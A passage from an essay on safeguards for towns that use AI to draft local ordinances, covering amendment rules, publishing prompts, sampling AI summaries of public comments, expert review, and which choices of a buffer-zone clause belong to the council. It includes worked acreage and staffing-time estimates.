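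An open rule allows amendments, so it directly addresses the agenda setter's power. If the draft sets a figure of 80, somebody can propose 50. A hearing addresses a different problem, which is that nobody in the room knows what the text will do. Statesboro's council used an open procedure to change the main policy in its data centre ordinance, although one case can't show that hearings usually have such effects.

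Enríquez, Pei and Pentland point out that hearings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill over shift workers and people who speak another language at home. A town can reduce this bias by accepting written and recorded comments as well. Late amendments also create new faults. A change to the definition of a short-term rental, for example, may leave the old number in the clause on fines, so the reviewer needs to see the text again after the hearing.

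Disclosing the use of AI before the vote takes almost no effort. Labels and warnings did little to reduce AI's influence in the experiments described earlier, but disclosure can prompt councillors to ask whether a person chose the figures. It also matters to lawyers, because courts sometimes interpret a law by asking what the legislature intended. MediaLaws warns that machine-written wording may add an unforeseen *intentio machinae* (intention of the machine) to the legislator's own.

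Readers will soon learn little from a label disclosing only that AI was used if every document has one. Publishing the prompts with the draft is much more useful, as the Bellingham contract showed. Some prompts will contain personal details or legal advice, which an official would have to remove first. Officials may also use private accounts for requests they don't want published, so the rule needs to cover any tool used for the town's work.

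### Summaries, floods and expert readers

Checking a sample of answers guards against summaries that leave out a small group. The sample has to be random, since one drawn from the largest themes will mostly confirm those themes. If 100 of 5,000 answers come from cleaners, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A single unusual answer is easy to dismiss, so the town might want a sample that is likely to include at least three. A sample of 300 has about a 94% chance of doing so. At the 19 seconds per answer that reviewers of Consult's themes needed, checking 300 answers would take about an hour and a half.

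A sample of 300 could still miss a group of ten people. Letting respondents contest the themes recorded for their own answers would help such a group, much as the critique rounds in the Habermas Machine gave dissenters a second chance. The council would then have to pay someone to handle the objections.

Limits on how much people may submit are meant to address floods of comments, which online discussion platforms have more experience with than councils do. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland describe platforms that limit how often each person may comment, because unlimited commenting lets a few people dominate. Some also require people to engage with others' views before adding their own. A consultation could accept one submission per person on each question. That would be unfair to a tenants' union writing for 300 members, unless the union may say how many people it represents and the clerk can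 check the number. Any limit tied to individuals also makes it harder to comment anonymously.

The last safeguard, expert review, is the most expensive, and several of the others depend on it. Somebody has to notice the missing appeal procedure, and research on automation bias suggests that experts in the subject do better than volunteers, but experts are scarce. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026) reports a chronic shortage of legislative drafters. Michelle Daley, president of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, told the paper that Caribbean laws are often not systematically online, so an AI may have to rely on news stories about them. Its drafts then need more checking, in places that may have few people to do it. Towns that can't afford a drafter could share one, and a town that saves a week of drafting by using AI could put part of the saving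 towards the drafter's pay.

### Zamboni's line and the 500 feet

These safeguards assume that some choices should belong to people and others can go to a machine. In an abstract reproduced on Legal Theory Blog, Mauro Zamboni separates the two by distinguishing a legislature's epistemic functions from legislative judgement. The epistemic functions are acquiring, organising, analysing, comparing and communicating knowledge, which he says AI can strengthen. Legislative judgement means deciding the future direction of the law, balancing competing interests, justifying the choice in public and taking responsibility for it. Zamboni notes that AI's knowledge depends on the past while laws create a future, and he argues that this judgement should stay with the institutions that hold legislative authority.

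The rule that keeps tiny homes 500 feet from existing subdivisions is a good test of the division. An AI can certainly help with the knowledge. It can find out which distances other cities use, and it can work out how much land each distance rules out. Take a square subdivision 1,000 feet on each side, which covers about 23 acres. The land around it that a buffer closes to tiny homes is

4 × 1,000 × d + π × d²

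where d is the distance in feet and the result is in square feet. In acres, that gives:

| Buffer | Land closed to tiny homes around one subdivision |
|---|---|
| 250 feet | 27 acres |
| 400 feet | 48 acres |
| 500 feet | 64 acres |
| 1,000 feet | 164 acres |

The choice between 27 acres and 64 is a matter of judgement, because it requires weighing existing homeowners' wishes against the needs of people who can't afford an ordinary house. So far the division works well, and it also explains what went wrong with the draft, where a number that somebody should have decided appeared to have been looked up.

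The next clause is harder because it has to specify where the 500 feet begin. That choice belongs to the council too, although it looks like a technical detail that a drafter can settle. If the outermost houses stand 50 feet inside the subdivision's boundary, measuring from the houses instead of the boundary reduces the closed land from 64 acres to about 55. The nine acres this opens might have room for a good many tiny homes. Even the table involves some judgement, because it shows acres but not how many families want a tiny home or how many neighbours would mind one.

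Zamboni's division therefore works better as a question to ask about each item than as a way to sort tasks in advance. The instruction "Draft a buffer clause" mixes both functions, while "show what changes at four distances, and leave the distance blank" largely keeps them separate. Bresciani's condition leads to the same practice for a different reason. The public can debate a blank with a table beside it, but few residents will think to debate the figure 500 in the middle of a finished clause.

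### One ordinance, redesigned

The rental ordinance can show how much time the safeguards would add if used together. The town has a seven-member council, one clerk and a part-time lawyer shared with neighbouring towns. At present the clerk asks an AI for a draft, and the council votes two weeks later. The hours below are illustrative rather than measured, and cover only the time added to that procedure.

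| Week | Step | Added hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Members record aims and red lines; the clerk combines them | 5 |
| 1 | The clerk gets three drafts from different briefs and lists where they differ | 4 |
| 2 | The clerk lists 20 numbers and powers with their sources | 5 |
| 2 | Members settle each open choice at a public meeting and put their names to it | 12 |
| 3 | The clerk publishes the draft, the list and the prompts | 1 |
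| 3–4 | The lawyer reviews the draft, with two planted faults to test the review | 7 |
| 5 | The clerk checks a sample of the comments and deals with objections to the summary | 4 |
| 6 | Members hold a hearing, move amendments and vote on the corrected text | 16 |
| | **Total** | **54** |

Each member would spend four extra hours, the clerk 20 and the lawyer six. The vote would come about four weeks later than it does now, which would be a serious delay in an emergency but is a modest one otherwise. Eleven weeks passed between the draft of Kingsland's data centre rules and the vote, enough time for every step in the table.

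The definition of a short-term rental shows how the steps work together. The three drafts set the limit at 30, 28 and 90 nights. The clerk's list shows that an AI produced all three numbers and that no person chose them. In the first week, a council member wrote that the rules mustn't catch people who come to the town to work. She now asks about a nurse on a three-week contract, whom all three drafts would catch. The council adds an exemption for people with a local employer, and the clerk puts the member's name beside it. Without the member's note, the council might have debated only the number of nights and overlooked the nurse.

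A town that passes 40 ordinances a year couldn't do all this for each one, because it would take 2,160 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a year. For texts that contain few choices, such as Kingsland's anti-discrimination policy, the list, the published prompts and the lawyer's review might be enough, and would take 13 hours or less per text. If eight ordinances a year had the full procedure and 32 the short one, the total would be about 850 hours. Whoever decides which texts qualify for the short procedure could keep an awkward choice away from the public, so any two members should be able to demand the full one.

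Even under the short procedure, Kingsland's water superintendent would have received a list that included "$25 a year for each device" with no one's name beside it.
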